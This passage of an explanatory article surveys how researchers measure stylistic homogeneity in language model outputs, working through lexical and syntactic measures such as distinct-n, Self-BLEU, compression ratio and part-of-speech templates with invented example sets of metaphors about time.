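# Measuring stylistic homogeneity in language model outputs

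## What it means for outputs to be alike in style

Stylistic homogeneity is how closely a group of texts resemble one another in the way they are written: their word choice, grammar, punctuation, layout, and habitual openings and endings. In research on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the texts are usually answers that one or several models gave to the same prompt. Users have long complained that such answers read alike. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, a manuscript from the research group EleutherAI, mentions the best-known complaint, that ChatGPT seems unable to produce more than a handful of jokes. Researchers still disagree about how alike the answers are, and in which features, partly because they have measured different things under the same name.

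Repetitive prose is a nuisance, especially for someone who asks for ten ideas and gets the same one ten times. It could also have longer-term effects. Developers now train models partly on text that other models wrote, and Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, cite earlier work in which repeated rounds of such training made the rarer kinds of text gradually disappear. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute much of the published evidence but warn that if billions of people do creative work with models that converge on a narrow range of answers, human expression as a whole could narrow too. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, cites two studies that point that way. In one, different users who worked with a model arrived at more similar ideas. In the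 other, essays that people wrote with a chat-trained model varied less in meaning than essays they wrote with a model without that training. As Dhingra reports them, both results concern ideas and meaning rather than wording.

Sameness is not always a fault. If someone asks for the capital of France, the answer should never vary, though Dhingra adds that varying the phrasing does no harm.

### How one prompt yields many answers

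A language model writes one token at a time; a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A procedure called the decoder then selects one token and adds it to the text. If the decoder draws at random according to the probabilities, the same prompt can produce different answers. Every token becomes part of the context for the next, so one early difference can change the rest of the answer.

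Two settings shape the draw. Temperature, written T, divides the scores before they become probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(score of i / T) ÷ sum of exp(score of j / T) over all tokens j

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case of four candidate tokens with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

| Candidate | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
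|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Token 2 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Token 3 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Token 4 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

A low temperature concentrates probability on the most probable token, and a high one spreads it more evenly. As the temperature approaches zero, the decoder always picks the most probable token, so it gives the same answer on every run if the hardware and software conditions stay fixed.

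The other setting, top-p, cuts off the unlikely tail. The decoder ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least p, and rescales that group to sum to one. In the toy case at temperature 1 with p = 0.9, the top two tokens add up to only 0.839, so the decoder also keeps the third and drops the fourth. The remaining probabilities become roughly 0.65, 0.21 and 0.14. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) proposed the method because decoding that maximizes probability produced bland or looping text. With GPT-2 Large, always choosing the most likely token produced repetition in about 74% of cases, compared with 0.4% for top-p at 0.95 and 0.3% for human text. These figures measure repetition within a single text, not similarity between separate answers. Several recent studies of homogeneity sample at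 temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9, the settings used in *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which argued that models converge on similar answers to open-ended questions.

Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10^93 possible 20-token sequences for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Answers come out alike when a model assigns most of the probability to a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, and training sets those probabilities.

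### Base models, post-training and checkpoints

Training first produces a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Given a question, a base model may well continue with more questions, so developers add post-training, usually in several stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example instructions paired with good answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses ranked pairs of answers to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model generates answers, a program checks them, for instance against the known solution of a mathematics problem, and training reinforces those that pass. Older work often uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk,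 Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) studies a version in which a second model learns to predict which of two answers people prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward.

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved at one point in its training. If the developer has released the checkpoints, researchers can sample answers from successive ones to look for the stage at which variety falls. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models for which the Allen Institute for AI published the training data and the checkpoints from every stage.

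Stage names can mislead anyone who compares model families. Olmo 3 goes through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, except for the RL-Zero variant, which goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. For Apertus 1.5 8B, another open model, *Represented but misread* (2026) lists SFT, then reinforcement learning, then DPO, then a final alignment stage. Even "base" is a matter of degree. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately mixed some instruction data and reasoning traces into the later part of base training, so the Olmo 3 base model had already been trained on the kind of text that post-training would teach it to write.

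### Style and content

Style is how a text expresses its content (its ideas, claims and subject). *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) illustrates the difference with crowdworkers' replies to the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" One set includes "Pretty much everything", "Nothing, really" and "Why do you even care?" Another includes "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and "Very little, it was uneventful". The wording varies in both sets, but the replies in the second all mean the same thing.

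Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, divide similarity more finely into semantic, lexical, syntactic, structural, and "stylistic & presentational" types. Semantic similarity corresponds roughly to content and the other types to style in the broad sense, although Qiu and colleagues also count overlap in wording as semantic, reasoning that it measures what two answers have in common. Their annotators had no trouble rating meaning and form separately, and gave one pair of answers to the same question 3 out of 5 for similarity of meaning and 1 for similarity of form.

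The distinction between form and content also matters for temperature and top-p. Tevet and Berant found that counts of repeated phrases correlated closely with temperature but were poor at distinguishing sets of outputs with varied content from sets without it. They concluded that such settings mostly change form. The inference is indirect and based on models of GPT-2's generation, but it is a reason not to treat a more varied vocabulary as evidence of a wider range of ideas.

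### Which answers to compare

Within-model diversity is how much one model's answers differ from each other, and between-model diversity is how much answers differ from one model to another. If one model always compares time to a river and another always compares it to a thief, neither shows any within-model diversity in its choice of image, but the two models differ completely in that choice. If both use the river half the time and the thief half the time, each model's answers vary, but nobody could tell the models apart by their images.

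Answers can also vary per input, meaning among answers to one prompt, or across inputs, meaning among answers to different prompts. Kirk and colleagues give a formula for each. They sampled 16 answers to each of N = 500 prompts and let D stand for any measure that assigns a diversity score to a set of texts:

per-input diversity = (1/N) × [D(all answers to prompt 1) + … + D(all answers to prompt N)]

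across-input diversity = D(one answer to prompt 1, …, one answer to prompt N)

If a model answered every request for a poem about time with the same poem, and every request for a poem about bread with another, it would have no per-input diversity, but its answers could still differ greatly across inputs. Because the subjects differ across inputs by design, anything the answers still share, such as a stock opening or a closing offer of help, is more likely to be style.

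A single answer can also contain variety. Dhingra notes that current models tend to include several perspectives in one reply, at the expense of differences between replies. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, 132 of the 750 responses offered several metaphors to choose from, and most of those 132 came from five models. Such lists may contain many ideas and still be nearly identical to one another.

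### Two sets of answers about time

Two small invented sets of answers to the prompt "Write a metaphor about time" make the difficulty concrete.

| SET P | SET T |
|---|---|
| Time is a river that carries us onward. | Time is a thief that steals our youth. |
| Hours flow past like water heading for the sea. | Time is a candle that burns our days. |
| We drift downstream, and the current never turns back. | Time is a sculptor that shapes our faces. |
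| Like a stream, the years slip by without stopping. | Time is a train that leaves our station. |

SET P expresses one idea, time as moving water, in varied wording, while SET T fits four ideas into one template. Measured by the number of images, SET P is more homogeneous, since it has one and SET T has four. SET T is more homogeneous if we count shared words. Its four sentences have five of their eight words in common, in the same positions, whereas no word appears in all four sentences of SET P. Which set is more homogeneous therefore depends on the dimension we choose. Rios-Sialer (2026) argues more generally in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* that diversity means something only in relation to a context, so whoever measures it has to state which differences matter.

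Even "content" may be too vague a term. Schaeffer and colleagues use a scheme from the critic I. A. Richards, which divides a metaphor into its tenor (the subject, here time), its vehicle (what the writer compares the subject to) and its ground (what the writer asserts by comparing them). SET T has four different vehicles, but its grounds are more alike, so judged by ground it looks rather uniform in content too. In the thief, candle and sculptor metaphors, time wears people down. The train metaphor is a looser match, in which time leaves people behind.

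Tests of diversity measures do not always include both patterns. Tevet and Berant encouraged their crowdworkers to vary the wording in every set, whether or not the content varied, so their content test has many sets like SET P but none deliberately made like SET T. Real answers often show both kinds of sameness at once. *Artificial Hivemind* prints "Time is a river, ceaselessly flowing, carrying us along its currents" beside another answer that begins "Time is a river, constantly flowing forward". The answers share both an image and an opening, and a single similarity score cannot show which of these produced it.

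### Is a recurring metaphor style or content?

The river metaphor appeared in 80.5% of the 750 responses that Schaeffer and colleagues collected. They treat the vehicle, here the river, as content, because a claim that responses cluster around a few ideas is about what is said. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) make the same distinction in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, treating the vehicle as the idea and "[topic] is a [vehicle]" as the format.

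Their experiments give this division some support. They fine-tuned a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 950 general instructions plus 30 metaphors that taught the format without using any of the five test topics or their usual vehicles. For four of the five topics, one vehicle was clearly the most common in the tuned model's metaphors. When Fortier and colleagues changed the format to "Like [vehicle], [topic] is…", the distribution of vehicles stayed similar, though less concentrated. In another run, they added one food metaphor for each topic, with time as a sandwich. The model did not adopt the sandwich, and 48% of its new metaphors about time still used a river. In a separate test, the training data had to include five to seven copies of an implausible metaphor before the model adopted it. So a trainer can change the template without changing the vehicles much, as one would expect if template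 and vehicle were separate properties. The weaker concentration under the "Like" format suggests that the separation is incomplete.

But readers recognize writers partly by the images they use, and researchers who try to isolate style keep finding content in it. *Learning Interpretable Style Embeddings via Prompting LLMs* (2023) describes a system that scores texts on a long list of style attributes. Its developers filtered out attributes that described content, but 3% of the remaining ones still did. They doubt that style and content can be fully separated, because some content features help to identify an author. *Same Author or Just Same Topic?* (2022) describes a test in which a program has to match a sentence with either one in the same style about something else or one with the same content in a different style. The first sentence of SET P, "Time is a river that carries us onward",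 presents the same choice. It has the same idea as "Hours flow past like water heading for the sea" and almost the same structure as "Time is a thief that steals our youth".

A workable way to separate style from content is to look at what the prompt asked for. "Write a metaphor about time" asks for a comparison, so the vehicle, such as a river, counts as content, while the template counts as style. If the same river kept appearing unrequested in answers about pensions, grief and software, a reader could fairly call it style. The same image can therefore be content when comparing answers to one prompt and style when comparing answers across prompts. Even for the time prompt, the vehicle is only a rough stand-in for content, because the same vehicle can express different ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* includes one answer about change, in which nobody can step into the same water twice, and another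 about loss, in which the river sweeps moments away like fallen leaves.

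## Measures of repeated words and phrases

The simplest measures of homogeneity count words. Researchers use the term "lexical diversity" for both the richness of the vocabulary within a single text and how little the wording of separate texts overlaps. If a model gives the same ten-word answer ten times, and no word repeats within the answer, each answer has as rich a vocabulary as ten words allow, but there is no diversity between the answers. Homogeneity concerns the second property, but the formulas for the two are so similar that a finding about one can easily be mistaken for a finding about the other.

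### Vocabulary inside a text

The type-token ratio divides the number of different words in a text (types) by the total number of words (tokens). "Time is a river that carries us onward" has eight words, all different, so its ratio is 1. The ratio falls as a text grows, because writers have to reuse words such as "the" and "of". Liu, Sabour and colleagues point out in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) that psychologists ran into this problem in the 1940s, when they used the ratio to assess the speech of children with communication disorders and found that it fell as a child said more.

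MTLD, the measure of textual lexical diversity, avoids most of the problem by measuring how many words it takes, on average, for a text's type-token ratio to drop to a fixed level, usually 0.72. A program reads the text from the start and recomputes the ratio after every word. When the ratio falls below 0.72, the program counts one "factor", resets the ratio and continues from the next word. Any words left at the end count as part of a factor, in proportion to how far their ratio has fallen from 1 towards 0.72. The program divides the number of words by the number of factors, repeats the process from the last word to the first, and averages the two results to get the score.

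The two invented sets of metaphors about time illustrate the calculation when the four sentences of each set are joined into one text. In SET T, the set built on one template ("Time is a thief that steals our youth"), the ratio first drops below 0.72 at the thirteenth word, when nine of the 13 words are different. The second factor takes 14 words, and the remaining five are all different, so they add nothing to the factor count. Dividing 32 words by two factors gives an MTLD of 16, and reading the text backwards also gives 16. In SET P, the set that describes time as moving water in varied wording, the ratio never falls below 0.72. It ends at 31/35, about 41% of the way from 1 to 0.72, so the MTLD is 35 ÷ 0.41, or roughly 86. A figure extrapolated from 35 words isn't very reliable. MTLD suits much longer texts, where its advantage is that extra length simply adds more factors.

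Another fix, the moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR), computes the ratio inside a sliding window of fixed length and averages over all windows. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) used it on 120 texts by language models and 240 by people. The models' texts had the higher MATTR (42.99 against 38.49), even though they were much longer (466 words on average against 273). In contrast, almost all the studies reviewed in the survey *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025) reported a poorer vocabulary in machine text, and only two reported the opposite. The choice of measure may explain some of the disagreement, as the survey covers several. Vocabulary richness reveals little about homogeneity in any case, because a model can use the same rich vocabulary in every answer.

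### Distinct-n

To measure the second property, the simplest method is to pool the answers and compute something like a type-token ratio for the whole pool. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015) introduced this score, distinct-n, to deal with chatbots that gave the same dull reply to everything. On film dialogue, four stock replies such as "I don't know" and "Oh my god" made up 32% of all the responses from standard systems. In the form now usual,

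distinct-n = number of different n-grams ÷ number of all n-grams

where an n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. SET P has 35 words, of which 31 are different ("the" occurs three times, "like" and "a" twice each), so its distinct-1 is 31/35, or 0.89. SET T has 17 different words out of 32, or 0.53. For distinct-2, the program lists the two-word runs within each sentence. All 31 runs in SET P are different, which gives a score of 1. SET T has 28 runs, but "time is" and "is a" each occur four times, so only 22 are different and the score is 0.79. By both counts the set with one idea is the more diverse.

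These scores depend on small choices in how words and runs are counted. If the program treats "Like" and "like" as different words, SET P rises to 32/35. The 2015 paper divided the number of different two-word runs by the number of words, which would lower SET T's distinct-2 to 22/32, or 0.69. The number of answers matters even more. The paper's baseline system had a distinct-1 of 0.023 on a Twitter test set of 2,114 conversations. That score is low partly because the system's answers were dull, but also because any large pool of English reuses the common words thousands of times. A distinct-n score therefore means little without the size of the pool it came from.

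*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (Shaib, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2025) compares several measures of repetition. One of them, the n-gram diversity score, divides the number of distinct word sequences by the total number of sequences, separately for sequences of one, two, three and four words. It then adds the four ratios, so its maximum is 4.

### Self-BLEU and self-repetition

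Distinct-n gives no indication of which answers resemble each other, or whether the repetition occurs within an answer or between answers. Self-BLEU compares each answer with the rest. It borrows BLEU, a score for machine translation that checks how many of a translation's n-grams also occur in reference translations. *Towards More Effective Table-to-Text Generation* (2024) describes the usual recipe, which takes the proportion of matching n-grams for each length of run, forms the geometric mean of these proportions and applies a penalty if the text is too short. With runs of up to four words,

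BLEU = brevity penalty × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

where p1 is the proportion of single words that match, p2 the proportion of two-word runs, and so on. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, turned this into a diversity measure by treating each generated text in turn as the translation and all the others as its references:

Self-BLEU = average over all answers of BLEU(this answer, compared with the rest)

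A higher Self-BLEU means less diversity. In SET T, every sentence shares five of its eight words and two of its seven two-word runs with the other sentences. When Self-BLEU counts runs of at most two words, each sentence scores the square root of 5/8 × 2/7, which is 0.42, and so does the set. SET P scores 0 because no two-word run occurs twice. With the usual limit of four words, SET T also scores 0 unless the software applies smoothing. Its sentences share no four-word run, so p4 is zero, which makes the whole product zero.

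Published values therefore vary widely. Zhu and colleagues trained six systems to write image captions and reported Self-BLEU between 0.92 and 0.97 for runs of up to two words, and between 0.58 and 0.85 for runs of up to four. Shaib and colleagues found values from 0 to 0.047 on summaries of news articles. Captions are shorter and more formulaic than news, but the number of texts also matters, since each additional text is another place to find a match. *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019) criticizes the original description of Self-BLEU for leaving this number unclear, and uses 1,000 sentences, each scored against the other 999. Every text is compared with every other, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of texts. Shaib and colleagues estimated that pairwise scores of this kind would take between 48 and 800 hours for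 a set of about 50,000 instructions.

Self-repetition is a narrower measure, aimed at the stock phrase. Salkar, Trikalinos and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Repetition in Abstractive Neural Summarizers*, looked for runs of four or more words that turned up in a system's summaries of different articles. Their score for a whole set is the proportion of summaries that contain at least one such run. For a single text they also count how many summaries contain each of its repeated runs, add up the counts and take a logarithm, so that a few extreme cases do not dominate. Shaib and colleagues use a variant restricted to runs of exactly four words:

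self-repetition of an answer = log(number of other answers containing its first four-word run + … + number containing its last + 1)

and then average over all the answers.

Salkar and colleagues also computed the score for summaries written by people, which gives the machine figures something to stand against:

| Source of summaries | People | BART | T5 | Pegasus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News (CNN/Daily Mail) | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
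| News (BBC XSum) | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Reddit posts | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Medical trials | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Scientific papers | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

BART, T5 and Pegasus, summarization models from before the chatbot era, all repeated phrases more than people did on news and medical trials, but not on Reddit posts. On scientific papers the score is useless because nearly every human abstract already contains a shared phrase. The repeated phrases are often more informative than the totals, since they can reveal a habit of style that recurs whatever the subject. A BART model trained on scientific papers and then given news articles wrote "this paper reports the results of an investigation" in 143 of 11,490 summaries, including one about the killer of a schoolgirl.

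Because a repeated run must have at least four words to count, a small change in wording can change the score sharply. SET T has a self-repetition of zero because the longest run its sentences share, "time is a", is only three words long. If each sentence began "Time is like a" instead, all four would contain a repeated run, and the set-level score of Salkar and colleagues would rise from 0 to 1.

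### Compression ratio

Compression programs such as gzip make files smaller by removing repetition, so the amount by which a file shrinks indicates how repetitive it is. To score a set of answers, a researcher joins them into one file, compresses it and divides:

compression ratio = size of the original file ÷ size of the compressed file

A higher ratio means a more repetitive set. Some papers, including *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026), invert the fraction, so a lower value means more repetition. Shaib and colleagues use the fraction above in their formula but describe its inverse in their prose, so readers should check which version a paper calculates before comparing published figures.

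*DEFLATE Compressed Data Format Specification version 1.3* (Deutsch, 1996) defines the format that gzip uses. The program searches the preceding text for a copy of what comes next. It can replace a repeat of 3 to 258 bytes (a byte is one plain English character) with a pointer that gives the copy's length and the distance back to it. It then assigns short codes to frequent symbols and longer codes to rare ones. In SET T, the second sentence can reuse "Time is a " and " that " from the first. It can also reuse "s our ", which appears in both "steals our" and "burns our". Unlike distinct-n, gzip works with characters and needs no definition of a word.

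Deutsch puts the usual ratio for English text at 2.5 to 3. In a comparison by Shaib and colleagues, news summaries written by people had a ratio of about 2.28, and summaries by six language models ranged from 2.36 to 2.72. The method is also fast. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) uses it because pairwise scores are impractically slow to compute for even a few hundred texts.

Gzip's pointers can reach back no more than 32,768 bytes, perhaps 5,500 words of English. *Less is More* (2022) describes this limit as an obstacle to classifying texts with gzip. It also makes diversity scores depend on the order of the answers. Fifty answers of 243 words each come to about 12,000 words, so when gzip reaches the last answer it can no longer find a match in the first. Grouping the answers by prompt will probably give a higher compression ratio than shuffling them, because similar answers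 lie closer together. A fair comparison between models needs at least the same prompts in the same order. Word order within the text matters too. *On the role of autocorrelations in texts* (2007) proposes gzip as a test of how connected a document is, arguing that shuffling the words destroys recurring patterns, so the text should compress less well.

Formatting also affects the score. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* runs gzip on the raw bytes of each text with no cleaning, so headings, asterisks, bullet marks and blank lines all count. If a model lays out every answer as a bulleted list, its ratio rises even when the words differ. This may be useful for measuring style in the broad sense, but researchers who want to measure only wording should strip the markup first.

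Researchers also compress texts one at a time, but this measures repetition within each text, which can be confused with similarity across texts. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) found that single machine-written texts shrank to 58.7% of their original size and human ones to 54.1%, so the machine texts were less repetitive internally. This does not contradict the higher compression ratios that Shaib and colleagues found for models' summaries, because they compressed whole sets, where a phrase shared by many texts saves space every time it recurs.

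### The problem of text length

The 2015 paper on distinct-n divided by the total number of words so that long replies would not gain an advantage, but this overcorrects. If SET T is extended with more sentences on the same template, each with three new words, every sentence adds eight words to the total but only three to the count of different words. Distinct-1 is 0.53 for four sentences, 0.44 for ten and 0.38 for a hundred, although the way of writing has not changed. Liu and colleagues showed the same effect by sampling 2,000 sentences at each of several lengths, with words drawn from one fixed artificial distribution. Distinct-1 fell sharply as the sentences grew longer.

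Real texts show how badly this can mislead. Shaib and colleagues scored 500 news articles twice, once in full and once using only the first three sentences:

| Text | Average words | N-gram diversity (higher = more varied) | Compression ratio (higher = more repetitive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full articles | 452 | 2.64 | 2.62 |
| First three sentences | 76 | 3.04 | 2.37 |
| GPT-4 summaries | 55 | 3.12 | 2.36 |

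The same journalists wrote the texts in the first two rows, yet the full articles look much less diverse. Taken at face value, the scores also mean that GPT-4's summaries are more varied than the articles they summarize. Self-BLEU depended on length far less than the ratio-based scores did.

Length is a particular problem in research on chatbots because they write so much. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), models' responses averaged 243 words, compared with 78.5 for people's, and scored as less diverse on Self-BLEU. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) warns that n-gram scores may penalize instruction-trained models simply for giving longer answers, which would distort comparisons with their base models. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* also plotted the number of different words against the amount of text. This test is fairer because it compares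 the sources at equal amounts of text, and the vocabulary of the human texts still grew much faster.

Liu and colleagues proposed expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD) as a correction. Instead of dividing by the number of words, it divides by the number of different words to expect in a text of that length. Suppose a program draws C words at random from a vocabulary of V equally likely words. The chance that a single draw misses a given word is (V − 1)/V, so the chance that all C draws miss it is ((V − 1)/V)^C. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance that the word appears at least once, and multiplying by V gives the expected number of different words. With N for the number of different words actually found,

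EAD = N ÷ (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])

Liu and colleagues tested EAD on ten dialogue systems. On one dataset, two systems had the same distinct-1 score, although one's replies averaged 9.9 words and the other's 8.7. The system with the longer replies scored higher on EAD, and crowdworkers also rated its sets of replies as more diverse.

EAD's correction grows with the size of the pool. With a vocabulary of 30,522, the size Liu and colleagues used in their simulation, a pool of 100,000 words has an expected count of about 29,400, so the divisor shrinks by more than two thirds. For a pool of 1,000 words the expected count is 984, and EAD is almost the same as distinct-1. The hundred sentences on SET T's template would score 0.39 instead of 0.38. The formula assumes that all words are equally likely, but in real English a few words make up much of the text, so repetition starts much sooner than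 the formula predicts. Liu and colleagues found that EAD fell for longer texts on Twitter data, so *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) is too generous when it calls EAD "length-independent". Liu and colleagues recommend checking how EAD behaves on the training data before using it.

EAD can exceed 1 when it is applied to longer runs of tokens. There are far more possible five-token runs than tokens, so a formula that sets V to the vocabulary size expects too few different runs. If V is 100,000 and 8,000 five-token runs are all different, the score is 1.04. Karouzos and colleagues, in their study of post-training, average EAD over runs of one to five tokens with V taken from the model's own vocabulary, and they cap the result at 1 for this reason.

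Cutting all texts to the same length is cruder but easier to understand. When Shaib and colleagues cut every text to the length of the shortest one for the same article, the compression ratios of the full articles and their first three sentences became almost identical (2.27 in both cases), as they should. But the order of the models changed. StableLM's summaries were the most repetitive before the cut, at 2.72, with Llama-2's at 2.54. Afterwards Llama-2's were by far the most repetitive, at 2.96, and StableLM's had dropped to 2.39. One possible reason is that truncation keeps only the beginning of each text, so a stock opening makes up more of what remains, while repetition near the end, such as a closing offer of help, no longer affects the score. Shaib and colleagues also object that adding a model with shorter outputs means recomputing the scores for all the others.

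Other researchers control for length without cutting the texts. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) ranks each text only against texts of the same length and reports its decile. Salkar and colleagues included summary length in a regression with the model and the training data. BART's summaries of the CNN/Daily Mail articles were almost twice as long as the human ones, which could have explained their repetitiveness, so the researchers capped BART's summary length and repeated the analysis. BART's excess repetition fell slightly but was still the largest of the three models.

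Researchers can also control length while the model writes. *Measuring Lexical Diversity of Synthetic Data Generated through Fine-Grained Persona Prompting* (2025) finds that diversity scores improve substantially when the prompt includes a length limit, and attributes this to less self-repetition. Shorter texts would have raised some of those scores anyway, so the size of the real improvement is hard to judge. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) instead penalizes changes of length during training. It also points out that varied length can itself be a form of diversity, which all these corrections tend to hide. If one model always writes five paragraphs and another writes anything from one line to a page, cutting all their answers to 50 words removes a difference in style that readers would notice.

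Comparisons are most convincing when the texts happen to be the same length. On the BBC articles, summaries by the model FlanT5 and by journalists both averaged 21 words. The compression ratio was 2.67 for FlanT5's summaries and 2.28 for the journalists', so length cannot account for the difference.

### The diversity package

Shaib and colleagues released their measures as a free Python package called diversity, along with a website that offers the same functions to people who do not program. Given a list of texts, a single command in the package computes the compression ratio, self-repetition, n-gram diversity and Self-BLEU, as well as scores based on grammar and on embeddings. The website also highlights word runs that several texts share, which helps researchers see what contributes to a score. Based on how much the scores overlapped, *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*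 recommends reporting the compression ratio, self-repetition and Self-BLEU, always with the length of the texts.

### What counting words cannot detect

Applied to the two sets about time, with EAD at a vocabulary of 30,522, the measures give these results:

| Measure | SET P (one idea, varied wording) | SET T (four ideas, one template) | A higher score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 | 0.89 | 0.53 | more varied |
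| Distinct-2 | 1.00 | 0.79 | more varied |
| N-gram diversity score | 3.89 | 3.19 | more varied |
| EAD, single words | 0.89 | 0.53 | more varied |
| MTLD, sentences joined | 86 | 16 | more varied |
| Self-BLEU, up to two words | 0 | 0.42 | less varied |
| Self-repetition, four words or more | 0 | 0 | less varied |

None of these measures rates SET T as more varied, because they all measure wording. Their major weakness is that they cannot detect paraphrase. "Hours flow past like water heading for the sea" and "We drift downstream, and the current never turns back" share only the word "the", so counting words cannot show that their meanings are similar.

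When responses share a template but use different nouns, as in SET T, distinct-n and Self-BLEU with short runs detect part of the pattern through the fixed words, but self-repetition misses it completely. If the template consisted only of grammar, with a new word in every position, all of these counts would miss it. They also miss a shared tone when the wording differs. For example, "What a great question!" and "I love that you asked this" both flatter the user but have no word in common.

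The counts can also include repetition caused by the prompt. Most answers to a request for a metaphor about time will contain the word "time", which lowers distinct-1 for every model. Comparing answers to different prompts, as Salkar and colleagues did, largely avoids this. The scores also do not measure whether the text makes sense, so a list of random words with no repeats has a perfect distinct-n.

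*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* uses compression ratio to measure how varied models' arguments in support of a value are, which treats variety of wording as a measure of variety of content. As with the two sets about time, one argument worded ten ways would score as more varied than ten different arguments that share a fixed phrasing.

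## Measures of sentence structure and other countable style features

To find grammar that answers share even when their words differ, researchers replace the words with grammatical labels and look for repetition among the labels.

### From words to structure

A part-of-speech tagger is a program that assigns each word to a word class. It turns the first sentence of SET T, the invented metaphors built on one template, into this sequence:

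| Time | is | a | thief | that | steals | our | youth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| noun | auxiliary | determiner | noun | pronoun | verb | pronoun | noun |

The other three sentences have the same sequence, so all four share a part-of-speech template eight words long. The Penn Treebank tags, a common and finer set of 36, distinguish singular from plural nouns. With those tags, "youth" and "station" would no longer match "days" and "faces", and the sentences would share only their first seven tags.

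A dependency parser also links each word to the word it depends on, forming a tree for each sentence. In the Universal Dependencies scheme, "thief" is at the top of the tree for "Time is a thief that steals our youth". "Time", "is", "a" and "steals" depend on "thief", "that" and "youth" depend on "steals", and "our" depends on "youth". Researchers can measure the depth of the tree or the average number of words each link spans (12 words over seven links here, or 1.7). *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) found that summaries by people had consistently deeper trees than summaries by models.

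The most detailed labels come from a formal grammar, a set of explicit rules that a computer can use to analyse a sentence completely. The English Resource Grammar, which linguists have developed since the 1990s, assigns a type to every phrase and every word. Its nearly 1,400 lexical types record both a word's class and how it behaves in a sentence. Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues give the example of "law" in *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025). The word has one type as an ordinary noun and another when a clause completes it, as in "There is a law that...". In their data, only the journalists used the second type.

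### Part-of-speech templates

Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, define a template as a run of tags that occurs at least a set number of times in a collection of texts. In practice they took the 100 most frequent runs of a given length, usually six tags. They report three scores:

template rate = number of texts with at least one template ÷ number of texts

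templates per token = average number of templates per text ÷ average number of words per text

CR-POS = compression ratio of the tag sequence

When tagged with Penn Treebank tags, the four sentences in SET T all share two six-tag runs. With a threshold of four occurrences, SET T therefore has a template rate of 1 and a templates-per-token score of 2/8 = 0.25. SET P, which describes time as moving water in varied wording, scores zero on both measures.

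A template can connect phrases that have almost no words in common. Shaib and colleagues' example is "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class", which share a seven-tag pattern and only one word. Their study covered models from 2023 and 2024. This selection shows the template rate, with templates per token in brackets:

| Writer | Film-review summaries | News summaries | Medical reviews |
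|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46% (0.040) | 36% (0.013) | 83% (0.049) |
| OLMo-7B | 97% (0.041) | 91% (0.025) | 74% (0.030) |
| Llama-3-70B | 99% (0.151) | 83% (0.024) | 100% (0.030) |
| GPT-4o | 98% (0.041) | 91% (0.026) | 96% (0.011) |

On film reviews and news, template rates are much higher for the models than for people, partly because a longer text has more chances to contain a template. The gap is smaller when templates are counted per token. GPT-4o's film summaries contain hardly more templates per token than the human ones, so most of that gap comes from length. On news, every model still had at least about twice as many templates per token as people. On medical reviews, which follow a fixed form, only two of the nine models exceeded people. The full news articles that were summarized, also written by journalists, had a template rate of 98%.

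OLMo's developers published its training data, so Shaib and colleagues could look for the source of its templates. About three quarters of the templates were among the most common tag sequences in a sample of the pre-training text, compared with about a third of randomly chosen sequences that were not templates. The model had therefore probably learned most of its templates before post-training, although post-training could still have made it use them more often.

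### Distances between dependency trees

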